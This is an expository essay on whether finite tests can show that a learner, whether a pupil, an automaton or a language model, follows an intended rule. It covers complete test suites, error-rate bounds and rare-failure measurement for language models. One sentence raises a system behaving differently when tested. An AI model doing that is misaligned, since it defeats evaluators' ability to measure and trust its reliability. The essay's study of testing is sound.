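A finite test can be conclusive if the tester knows from some other source that the number of states is small. Suppose the intended machine has n states and the learner has at most n. If the two differ anywhere, they differ on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs. To see why, sort the states of both machines into groups that respond alike to every single input, then to every pair of inputs, and so on. Once adding another input splits no group, adding more won't either. Since 2n states can form at most 2n groups, the splitting must end by length 2n − 1. The tester can therefore stop after trying every sequence of that length.

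This may still be far too many tests, as Moore knew. His example was a combination lock, which we can picture as a machine with n states and m keys. Each correct key moves the lock one state forward, any wrong key sends it back to the start, and nothing visible happens until it opens after n − 1 correct keys in a row. There are m^(n−1) possible combinations. A key press can complete at most one of them, and the first n − 2 presses complete none, so opening the lock takes at least m^(n−1) + n − 2 presses in the worst case. With ten keys and seven states, this is 1,000,005 presses, or nearly twelve days at one press a second.

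Clever testing doesn't help much with a combination lock, because a failed attempt gives no hint about which combination would open it. Similarly, a learner might add correctly until six particular digits arrive in a row, and a tester who never used that sequence would see nothing wrong.

### Nineteen sums for adding one

Engineers usually know which machine they want and need to check whether a given machine behaves like it. A *complete test suite* is a finite set of tests such that any learner from a stated class that passes them all is right on every input. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 independently published a way to build such suites, now called the *W-method*.

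A machine can add one to a decimal numeral by working from the right, as children do in column addition. It needs only two states, "carry" and "no carry", and it starts in "carry" because it has a 1 to add.

| State | Digit it reads | Digit it writes | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 0 to 8 | The digit plus 1 | No carry |
| Carry | 9 | 0 | Carry |
| No carry | Any digit | The same digit | No carry |

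Given 1299, the machine reads the last 9 and writes 0, does the same with the next 9, changes the 2 to 3 and copies the 1, which makes 1300. The tester has to write 99 as 099 so that there is a digit to receive the last carry.

*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes the W-method, in which each test has three parts. The first is a sequence from a *state cover*, a set of input sequences that take the intended machine to each of its states. The adding machine starts in "carry" and is in "no carry" after reading a 0, so its state cover contains the empty sequence and the digit 0.

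If the learner may have up to k more states than the intended machine, she then inserts every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs. When k is 0, these are the empty sequence and the ten single digits.

Finally she adds *distinguishing inputs*, which show what state the machine is in. A single 0 is enough here, since the machine writes 1 if it is carrying and 0 if it isn't.

With one digit inserted, the tests are the twenty numerals 00 to 09 and 000, 010, 020 and so on up to 090. The test 00 is redundant because a learner who works through 000 from the right has already done everything that 00 requires. The tests with nothing inserted are redundant for the same reason. This leaves nineteen sums, in which the learner has to add one to each number from 1 to 9 and to 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90.

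These nineteen sums are conclusive if the learner has at most two states. When it reads two 0s in a row, it writes 1 and then 0, so it must have been in a different state each time, and these are its only two states. It can read any of ten digits in each state, which gives twenty combinations of state and digit. The tests show what the learner writes in all twenty, and the final 0 shows which state comes next. Nineteen tests are enough because 000 covers two combinations. The tester now knows the learner's whole table, which gives the right answer for a numeral of any length. Testing every sequence of three digits would also be conclusive, but would take 1,000 tests.

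Now suppose that Smith forgets to carry only when the next column has a digit other than 0. She correctly answers 10 to 9 + 1, but she also answers 10 to 19 + 1 and 90 to 99 + 1. She passes all nineteen tests. Smith has three states, because after a 9 she treats a 0 as if she were carrying and any other digit as if she weren't. The tester wrongly assumed that she had at most two.

Allowing for one extra state means inserting up to two digits. The suite then grows to 190 tests, including 019, which exposes Smith. Each extra state multiplies the number of tests by ten, so a suite that allows for k extra states has 19 × 10^k tests. An exception hidden behind six particular digits needs only five extra states, but a suite guaranteed to find it has 1.9 million tests. Allowing for ten extra states would require 190 billion tests, which would take about 6,000 years at one per second.

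This growth also occurs with inputs other than decimal numerals. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) states that the number of tests is at most proportional to the square of the number of states in the intended machine, multiplied by the number of inputs to the power k + 1. Later methods produce smaller suites in practice, mainly by choosing the distinguishing inputs better. They don't improve on the W-method in the worst case, because the tester can't avoid the inserted sequences.

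The guarantee also assumes that the learner makes no slips and starts each test in the same state. A pupil who changes his method after the twentieth question is carrying memory from one question to the next, and this memory counts as extra states if the tester treats the whole session as one long test.

### Where the bound comes from

Vaandrager and Melse find it somewhat surprising that researchers have paid so much attention to suites of this kind. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs usually has no sensible way to put a small upper bound on the number of states. Each additional yes-or-no variable inside a program can double that number, so ten forgotten variables could multiply it by 1,024. F. C. Hennie wrote in 1964 that the method would not be practical for machines with appreciably more states without further work.

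One response is to assume something about how the machine is organised. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) uses the example of a drinks machine with four inputs: a one-euro coin and buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. In an engineer's model of the machine, the espresso and tea buttons never do anything. A W-method suite that allows for two extra states has 112 tests. If the engineer leaves those two buttons out of the inserted sequences, only 12 remain. These still include the sequence that shows the model is wrong, in which two coins are inserted and the coffee button is pressed twice. The real machine serves a second coffee, but in the model it doesn't.

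The smaller suite is complete only if the omitted buttons are irrelevant to reaching new states. Kruger and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can't look inside the machine has no way to check this. They therefore combine several small suites, each based on a different assumption, and use more tests from those that have already found mistakes. This is a sensible way to find mistakes quickly, but passing the tests doesn't guarantee there are none.

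Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with the assumption that every state of the learner can be reached by an input sequence from a known list, usually the state cover, followed by at most k more inputs. The learner can still be very large. For a model of the internet-connection software in the operating system FreeBSD, with 55 states and 13 inputs, setting k to 2 allows for learners with up to 9,309 states.

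They also prove that the W-method's existing suites are complete for this larger class, so the tester gets the stronger guarantee without adding tests. For adding one, the 190 tests cover every learner with three states, and also learners with up to 21 states if every state is within one digit of the start or of the state reached after a 0. The tests reach each of those states, apply all ten digits there, and end with a 0 to check whether the learner keeps carrying. A tester who knew only that the learner had at most 21 states would need 19 × 10^19 tests.

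Some other methods are complete only for the smaller class. One of them produces five tests for a turnstile, which are enough if the turnstile has at most three states. A faulty turnstile with five states, each within one step of the known ones, passes all five tests but goes wrong when someone inserts a coin, pushes, inserts another coin and pushes again.

The assumption about distance seems more realistic than a small limit on the number of states, since a programmer's mistake often shows up soon after ordinary use of the program. It still excludes faults that appear only after a long, specific sequence of inputs, such as the one that opens a combination lock. How often faults in real systems fall within the new class is an open question. Vaandrager and Melse mention experiments on a speed monitor and an airbag controller in which test suites from the W-method and a closely related method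 found significantly more faults than ordinary random testing, even among faults outside the class for which the suites were complete.

### How many examples a class needs

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) introduced the *teaching dimension*, a measure that applies to any class of yes-or-no rules. A teacher can single out a rule by showing a learner a set of cases, with their correct answers, that fits no other rule in the class. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of cases that is enough to do this for every rule in the class. A tester who knows the intended rule can use that rule's cases as questions. A learner who answers them all correctly must be following the intended rule, provided the learner's rule is in the class.

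Suppose each rule in the class corresponds to a rectangle on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, and the answer is yes for squares inside the rectangle and no for all others. There are 44,100 such rectangles, but six examples are always enough to show that a learner has the right one. If the learner answers yes for two opposite corners of the correct rectangle, its own rectangle must cover all of the correct one. If it answers no for four squares just outside, one bordering each side, its rectangle can't extend any further. Six examples would also be enough on a grid of a million by a million squares.

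In other classes of rules, a tester may have to ask about every case. Suppose one rule accepts every case and, for each case, another rule rejects that case alone. Each case the learner accepts then eliminates only one rival to the rule without exceptions, so the tester can't confirm that rule until the learner has accepted them all. A teacher has the same problem when a pupil may have learned all but one of the 100 sums of two one-digit numbers and the teacher has no idea which one is missing.

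The difficulty comes entirely from the rule without exceptions, which is unfortunately the one examiners usually want to certify. Removing it from the class lowers the teaching dimension to 1, because each remaining rule is the only one that excludes its own special case. Goldman and Kearns prove that something similar happens whenever the teaching dimension is at its maximum, one less than the number of rules.

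*A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023) describes a measure that is less sensitive to one difficult rule. The teacher starts with the rules that need the fewest examples, removes them from the class, and repeats the process with the rest. In the class with single exceptions, this removes every rule that has an exception and leaves only the rule without exceptions. A cooperative learner who is shown no exception could infer that there is none, since a teacher with an exception in mind would have shown it. An examiner can't make the same inference, because a pupil with a gap in his knowledge doesn't choose questions to reveal it.

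Finding the smallest battery of tests that together eliminate every rival can also be hard. Computer scientists call this the *set cover problem*, and they know of no method that solves every large instance quickly. A quick alternative is to keep choosing the test that eliminates the most remaining rivals. The resulting battery may be larger than the smallest one, but by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals.

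### Learners who have memorised the answers

Some learners might have no general method, only a stored answer for each question. The philosopher Ned Block described the best-known example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It involves the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time and tries to tell which is which. In a conversation of limited length, the judge can type only finitely many things at each turn, and there are only finitely many sensible replies. Block imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply for every way the conversation could go and looks up the one it needs.

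Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence, although its replies are as good as an intelligent person's, and that whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the process that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the argument, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows it to be unintelligent. For someone testing whether a learner has grasped a rule, a more practical question is whether the learner could have stored all the answers.

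Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) argues that the table in Block's machine would be impossibly large for a test of any reasonable length, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, there would be 10^60 possible sequences of twenty remarks. His *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) estimates the longest test such a machine could pass in our universe, and argues that it is too short to be worth calling a Turing test. Block's machine remains conceivable, which may be enough for Block's argument about what intelligence *is*. But a tester who meets a real machine can rule out a complete table because it would be too large.

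The same argument applies to arithmetic. There are nearly 10^20 sums of two ten-digit numbers. A pupil who memorised one a second would need more than two trillion years to learn them all, and the answers would fill about 20 million drives of 20 terabytes each. With thirty-digit numbers there are nearly 10^60 sums, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A learner that can answer whichever sum it is given must be working out at least some of the answers.

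This reasoning doesn't apply to a learner that has stored only the sums in the battery. The tester has to choose questions the learner couldn't have anticipated, for instance by drawing them at random. If a learner had stored a billion sums of two ten-digit numbers, the chance that a randomly chosen sum was among them would be about one in 80 billion.

The size argument also doesn't exclude short rival rules. A table for ten-digit sums needs an entry for every pair of numbers, but quus needs only the instructions for addition and one more line. Raising its threshold from 57 to 9,999,999,000 adds a few characters, and the rule then agrees with addition on all but a tiny fraction of ten-digit sums. A learner with enough memory for the addition rule will usually have enough for this one too.

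A limit on size makes the hypothesis class finite. For example, there are fewer than 2^101 programs of at most 100 bits. By a simple argument from Goldman and Kearns, the tester of a finite class never needs more tests than there are rivals to the intended rule, since each rival can be ruled out by one case on which it gives a different answer. But 2^101 is about 2.5 × 10^30, so the guarantee is of little practical use unless a much smaller set of tests also distinguishes the intended rule from all its rivals.

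### Settling on a rule without knowing it

Now suppose the tester has no limit on size or number of states but can keep asking questions forever. E. Mark Gold analysed this kind of situation in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). In Gold's model, a guesser receives an endless stream of information about an unknown language and guesses the language after each item. The guesser *identifies* the language *in the limit* if, after some finite number of items, the guess is right and never changes. The guesser may make any finite number of wrong guesses first, and need not be able to tell when it has made the last one.

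A tester can find out which rule a pupil is following by listing the possible rules and always guessing the first one that fits every answer so far. This works even if the list is endless, provided that the pupil's rule is on it, the tester can work out what each listed rule requires, and she eventually asks about every case. Only finitely many rules come before the pupil's, and each one that differs from his will fail on some case. After the last of those failures, she will guess his rule and never have reason to change her mind.

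Whether a finite test can be conclusive also depends on the kind of information available. Gold showed that someone who sees only sentences that belong to a language can't identify every language in some quite simple classes. One such class contains every finite set of sentences and one infinite language. Anyone who eventually guesses the infinite language after seeing enough of its sentences would make the same guess if those sentences were the whole of a finite language, and seeing them again would never correct the mistake. Someone testing a pupil's arithmetic is better off because she can ask for the answer to any sum.

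Barman and colleagues deny that learning in the limit answers Kripke's challenge. They seem right, since the method offers only a way to find the pupil's rule and assumes there is already a fact about what that rule requires in every case.

Suppose the tester's list begins with addition, followed by versions of quus with thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on. She asks for 1 + 1, then 2 + 2, and so on, since these sums are enough to distinguish all the rules on her list. If the pupil follows the version with threshold 57, he answers 5 to 57 + 57. She then drops addition, moves to the right version of quus, and knows that no other rule on her list fits. If the pupil is adding, her first guess is correct and she never changes it. But after any number of right answers, a version of quus with a higher threshold still fits them all, so she can never know that he is adding.

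## What random test cases say about the error rate

A tester who can't identify a pupil's rule can still measure how often the pupil goes wrong. The pupil's *error rate* is the probability of a wrong answer on a case drawn at random from a stated population. The tester can put a limit on this rate without a hypothesis class or a bound on the number of states, but she must choose the questions at random.

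Suppose the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 keeps adding 4 from there. If the teacher picks even numbers below 10,000 at random and asks what comes next, the pupil will be wrong on nine in ten of them. Two such questions will expose him 99 times in 100, even though he got all 500 steps up to 1000 right.

### 299 right answers in a row

If a learner's error rate is e, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. A learner with an error rate of 1% therefore has a chance of 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495 of answering 299 questions correctly, and learners with higher error rates have a lower chance. Statisticians therefore say that 299 correct answers in a row exclude an error rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. Excluding an error rate of 0.1% or more takes 2,995.

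The *rule of three* approximates the upper limit on the error rate as 3/n after n passes and no failures. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The formula doesn't include the population size, so 299 passes support the same claim about ten thousand sums as about ten billion.

Random questions can reveal the mistake of a learner who passes a complete test suite built on a false assumption. Smith, who forgets to carry unless the next digit is 0, passed all nineteen sums for adding one. She is wrong on 9% of the numbers below 1,000, so she would get at least one of fifty random ones wrong more than 99 times in 100. But a learner who errs only on numbers ending in one particular six-digit sequence has an error rate of one in a million, and will almost certainly pass 299 random questions.

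Confidence of 95% doesn't mean a 95% probability that the error rate is below 1%. Suppose a tester sees only learners with an error rate of 2%. About one in 420 of them will answer all 299 questions correctly, and none of those will have an error rate below 1%.

One wrong answer in 299 raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To exclude an error rate of 1% while allowing one wrong answer, the tester needs 473 questions, and she has to decide on that number beforehand. If she stops at 299 when all the answers are right, but goes on to 473 when one is wrong, a learner with an error rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing.

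In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the probability that a learner's next answer is right, assuming that every error rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before any questions were answered. After s right answers to n questions, that probability is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 299 right answers out of 299, the chance of a mistake on the next question is 1 in 301, or 0.33%. If one of the 299 answers is wrong, the chance is 2 in 301, or 0.66%.

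Under Laplace's assumption, the probability that the next m answers will all be right after n right answers in a row is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 299 right answers, this is 50% for the next 300 questions and 23% for the next 1,000, and it approaches zero as m grows. No run of right answers, however long, would make it at all probable that the learner is right on every case in an endless range, because the assumption gives no probability to an error rate of exactly zero. A teacher who thinks some pupils never make mistakes in addition should start from an assumption that gives a zero error rate some probability.

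### When the figures don't apply

These calculations require questions drawn from the population of interest, independent results and a learner that doesn't change. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that all three conditions are hard to meet when the learner is a language model.

Getting a million random sums of numbers below 1,000 right does not by itself show that a learner can add longer numbers. A learner who answers 5 whenever a number has more than three digits would get them all right too. Even within the range, the error rate depends on how often each kind of sum comes up. Only one in 10,000 of these sums has two one-digit numbers, so a learner who got only those wrong would still have a 97% chance of answering all 299 questions in a random test correctly, but would fail almost every sum that a child starting school meets.

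Engineers use the term *operational profile* for how often each kind of case comes up in use. Zhao reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first type for every one of the second would get right answers about 87% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be about 59%.

A tester cannot sample evenly from all the cases of a rule with an endless range, because no method of drawing whole numbers makes them all equally likely. Whatever method she uses, nearly all her draws will fall below some bound. A version of quus with a threshold above that bound will have a tiny error rate, although it differs from addition on infinitely many sums.

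Test results are not independent when mistakes come in groups. Suppose the 299 questions fill thirteen pages of 23, and the pupil gets each page either all right or all wrong, depending on whether he is concentrating. The tester then has only thirteen independent results, and if all are passes, they rule out only error rates above 21%. A language model's answers may be similarly linked if they belong to the same conversation or draw on the same retrieved documents.

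The estimate also assumes that the learner stays the same during and after the test. If the teacher corrects a misunderstanding after question 150, she is in effect testing a different pupil from then on and has to start counting again. A company that updates its model has to do the same. A system that behaves differently when tested also violates this assumption.

Mistakes in marking also weaken the result. If a marker overlooks half of all wrong answers, 299 apparent passes can rule out only error rates of 2% or more.

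### Failure rates too low to test

Excluding an error rate of e takes about 3/e tests, which becomes impractical when e is very small. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They estimate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

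Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years. If the system normally received one input a day and the tester could try ten a second, the wait with one copy would fall to 1.3 years. But flight-control software normally receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate would save no time.

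Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last of those faults would take 340,000 years. Frequent faults tend to show up first, which leaves the rare ones. In data from large IBM programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

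Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from a calculation like Laplace's. If a tester starts with no information about the failure rate and the system runs for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for as long again without failing. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, she would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours without failure. They also consider judging a system by earlier products built with the same method. If ten earlier products all met the standard, Laplace's formula still gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of missing it.

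Their argument shows that testing can't establish how reliable such systems are, not that the systems are unreliable. Testing can support more modest claims. British guidelines for nuclear plants never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and a tester can rule out a higher failure rate with about 30,000 passes.

### Rare failures of language models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question well one time and badly the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always picking the likeliest next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it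 gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A single good answer therefore doesn't show that a model handles a question reliably, though single answers to many random questions can still measure its overall error rate.

Some failures are concentrated on particular questions. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several arithmetic word problems. In one version of a problem about a juggler, he has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. The right number of blue golf balls is 24, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at low reasoning effort, answered 12. About 82% of its failures across all versions of the juggler problem involved the fraction 2/7.

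A tester can use such a pattern to ask fewer questions, through *importance sampling*. If 2/7 appears in 5% of the population but in half of her test questions, she counts each failure on it as a tenth of a failure, so the estimate still applies to the original population. Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer questions with this method, though the reduction was usually much smaller. On one problem they found failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% for two models that an ordinary test would hardly distinguish. But a tester has to find some failures before she can concentrate on them. When a million trials produced none, they could report only an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate.

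Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model trained to avoid a security mistake in computer code. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures, which by the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate but doesn't show whether the training made the mistake any rarer. The researchers therefore reversed the effect of the training, and went further in the same direction, until the mistake was common enough to measure. They then extrapolated back to estimate the trained model's failure rate. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Besides the model's answers, the method needs the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word before and after training.

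In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that hadn't yet appeared. They estimated how likely each test question was to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but they assume that later questions come from the same population and that the trend continues. An isolated exception, like the one in the quus rule, could break the trend without warning.

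Testers can make the population more realistic by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model writes the next reply in conversations that people had with earlier models. The choice of population can make a large difference. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found that the estimated probability of extremely long or repetitive answers varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. They present their figures as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of what users will see.

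### Checking a program without knowing the answers

The tests so far require someone to know the right answers. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to avoid this for *linear* functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises their work.

Suppose a program P should multiply a number from 0 to 999 by 7 and keep only the last three digits. The tester picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the first two answers add up to the third, again keeping only the last three digits. For example, a correct program gives 400 for 200, 415 for 345 and 815 for 545, and 400 + 415 = 815.

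If random checks fail with probability δ, and δ is below 2/9, the program agrees with some linear function on all but at most a fraction 2δ of inputs. To prove this, let g(x) be the most common value of P(x + y) − P(y) over all choices of y. Wherever P(x) differs from g(x), at least half of the checks that use x fail, so P and g differ on at most a fraction 2δ of inputs. The harder part of the proof shows that g is linear. If 299 random checks all pass, which takes 897 runs of the program, the tester can be 95% confident that the program agrees with a linear function on more than 98% of inputs.

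The linear function may be the wrong one. A program that multiplies by 8, or always answers 0, passes every check. In this example the tester can identify the function from its value at 1, which should be 7, but the program's answer to 1 might not match the function. She can instead calculate P(1 + r) − P(r) for a random r. Both inputs are random, so if the program differs from the function on at most 2% of inputs, the result equals the function's value at 1 at least 96% of the time. Repeating this and taking the most common result makes an error much less likely. The same method, called *self-correction*, works for any other input.

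The checks also don't show which inputs the program gets wrong. If it multiplies by 7 correctly except that it answers 0 for 500, it still has a 41% chance of passing 299 checks.

### Three right answers in a row

Schools and tutoring programs often rely on far fewer questions. A common *mastery rule* requires three correct answers in a row. By the error-rate formula, three correct answers exclude only error rates above 63%. Such rules can be reasonable if one assumes, as Bayesian knowledge tracing does, that a pupil who lacks the skill can only guess.

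A pupil who guesses among four options has a 1 in 64 chance of getting three questions out of three right. But a program that keeps asking until he gets three in a row right will eventually pass him, after 84 questions on average. With true-or-false questions the average is 14, and he has a 51% chance of passing within ten questions.

Requiring a longer run of correct answers passes fewer pupils who are guessing, but it also leads to what *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria* calls unnecessary over-practice. If pupils with the skill slip on one question in ten, 73% of them will get the first three right, but only 59% will get the first five right.

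Bayesian knowledge tracing updates its estimate after each answer. If P is the current probability that the pupil has the skill, S the probability of a slip and G the probability of a correct guess, then after a right answer the new probability is

P(1 − S) / [P(1 − S) + (1 − P)G].

Suppose 300 of 1,000 pupils have the skill, with S = 0.1 and G = 0.25. If the program knows nothing else about a pupil, P starts at 30% and rises to 61%, 85% and 95% after one, two and three right answers. About 219 of the pupils with the skill will get all three right, and so will about 11 of the 700 without it, so about 5% of those who pass lack the skill. If a pupil with three right answers then gets a fourth question wrong, P falls to 73%. This calculation leaves out the model's fourth parameter, the chance that a pupil learns the skill between questions.

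In *Defining Mastery*, Kelly, Wang and colleagues (2015) used data from the tutoring system ASSISTments to compare knowledge tracing with rules that require several right answers in a row. In one of their studies, they judged mastery by whether pupils got the next problem right, which is a sensible measure of a pupil's error rate on such problems.

A pupil may follow a rival rule instead of having the skill or guessing at random. For example, a pupil who never carries from the units column will be right on 55% of two-digit sums with random last digits. She will get three in a row right about 17% of the time, more than ten times as often as the guesser. On a worksheet where no sum requires carrying, she will get every answer right, and after three sums the program will calculate a 95% probability that she can add.

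## Choosing cases that separate rival rules

If a pupil may never carry, her answer to 19 + 19 is better evidence of whether she can add than her answers to a hundred sums that need no carrying. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows why. To compare two rules, A and B, a tester starts with the odds she gave them before the test, called the *prior* odds, and updates them after each answer:

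new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the answer if the pupil follows A) / (probability of the answer if he follows B)

Suppose a teacher thinks it nine times as likely that a pupil is adding as that he is following quus, a rule that matches addition only when both numbers are below 57. She asks for 5 + 7 and he says 12. That answer is equally likely under either rule, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. They are still 9 to 1 after a thousand correct answers to sums in which both numbers are below 57. Those answers do count against other possibilities, such as that he is guessing.

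She then asks for 68 + 57, and he says 125. If pupils slip on one question in a hundred, someone who adds will say 125 with probability 0.99, and someone who follows quus will say it with probability at most 0.01. The odds that he is adding rise to at least 891 to 1. If pupils never slip, this one answer rules out quus with a threshold of 57.

### Rivals with higher thresholds

Other versions of quus remain, with thresholds above 68. Suppose the teacher thinks the pupil could be following addition or a version of quus with any threshold k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and assumes the pupil makes no slips. A correct answer to N + N eliminates every threshold up to N, because both numbers have reached those thresholds. So a correct answer to 1,000 + 1,000 eliminates a thousand rivals, and after that, sums of smaller numbers eliminate no more of them.

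The rivals that survive are those with thresholds above N, and they keep exactly the prior probability the teacher gave them. Call their total T(N). Addition also keeps its prior probability, so the probability that the pupil is following one of the rivals is now

T(N) / (prior probability of addition + T(N)).

How small this is depends on how she spread her prior. In the table below, she gives addition 90% and the rivals 10%, but divides the 10% in three ways. She may halve the share with each step, so that threshold 1 gets half of it, threshold 2 a quarter, and so on. She may give threshold k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), which falls more slowly. Or she may give all the thresholds with d digits a combined share of 1/(d(d + 1)).

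| How she divides the 10% | After 9 + 9 | After 999 + 999 | After 9,999,999,999 + 9,999,999,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving at each threshold | 1 in 4,609 | Less than 1 in 10^300 | Less than 1 in 10^3,000,000,000 |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) for threshold k | 1 in 91 | 1 in 9,001 | 1 in 90 billion |
| 1/(d(d + 1)) for d digits | 1 in 19 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 100 |

In every row, the probability of a rival approaches zero as the numbers get longer but never reaches it. It would reach zero only if she had ruled out every threshold above some limit in advance. If that limit were a million, a correct answer to 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 would be conclusive.

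The pupil's right answers are little help in choosing between the rows, because under each of these priors a right answer was at least 90% likely from the start. The large sum works so well only because these rival rules, once they start giving wrong answers, give wrong answers for all larger numbers too. A pupil who answers 5 only when one of the numbers being added is between 57 and 99 would still get 1,000 + 1,000 right.

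### Grue and familiar words

The teacher therefore needs a reason to choose one prior over another. Nelson Goodman raised this problem with the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined in 2100 will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

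Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss the word. He added a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. People who had grown up with both words would need a date to define "green", as grue for things examined before 2100 and bleen for the rest.

Goodman's answer was that "green" is better *entrenched*: people have often used it to predict new cases from old ones, and have never used "grue" that way. He held that when two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched words.

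This is puzzling as an account of emeralds, because the history of English doesn't affect their colour. It works better for pupils, who learn arithmetic from people who add and never quadd. Those people's habits are therefore evidence about which rule a pupil has picked up.

A tester might instead base her prior on simplicity. To do this exactly, she could write each rule as the shortest possible computer program and halve the rule's prior for each extra bit. If the extra line in quus takes 20 bits, addition starts with odds of about a million to one (2^20) over quus. But Goodman's problem returns, because addition would be the longer program in a language with quus built in. A program of some fixed length can translate one language into the other, which limits how much the odds can differ between them. But if that program has 100 bits, the odds can still differ by a factor of 2^100, or about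 10^30, far more than addition's million-to-one advantage.

A preference for short programs also leaves considerable probability on very large thresholds. 10^100 takes only a few characters to write, so a version of quus with that threshold is hardly longer than the version with 57. A tester who relies on simplicity is closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

### The number game

Psychologists can study which rules people find likely. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people a few numbers between 1 and 100 that a hidden rule accepted, and asked how likely the rule was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two close to certain and nearly everything else close to impossible, although the rule "even numbers" also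 fits all four examples.

Tenenbaum's explanation combines a prior with the *size principle*. If someone draws the examples at random from the numbers a rule accepts, each has a probability of 1 divided by the size of that set. There are six powers of two up to 100, leaving out 1, and 50 even numbers. The probabilities of drawing the examples are:

- for powers of two, (1/6)⁴ = 1/1,296
- for even numbers, (1/50)⁴ = 1/6,250,000

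The four examples therefore favour powers of two by about 4,800 to 1, whereas 16 alone favours them by only 8.3 to 1. If the two rules were the only possibilities and were equally likely at the start, the probability that the rule accepts 10 would fall from 11% after one example to 0.02% after four.

No simple rule fits the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20, but many ranges of similar size do. The four examples favour 16 to 23 over 15 to 24 by only 2.4 to 1, and people's ratings of other numbers fell gradually with distance from the examples. Tenenbaum's model, with 5,083 possible sets, accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 74% without the size principle.

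However, the size principle can't exclude contrived rules. Tenenbaum mentions "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which accepts only the four numbers that people saw. It has a (1/4)⁴ = 1/256 chance of producing them, so the examples favour it over plain powers of two by about 5 to 1. People ignored it because they found it implausible to begin with, and the model leaves it out.

The principle also does not help a tester who picks the questions herself. When she asks for 5 + 7, the pupil's answer of 12 is equally likely under addition and quus, however many cases the two rules share. She has to rely on her prior and her choice of questions.

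### Priors for machines

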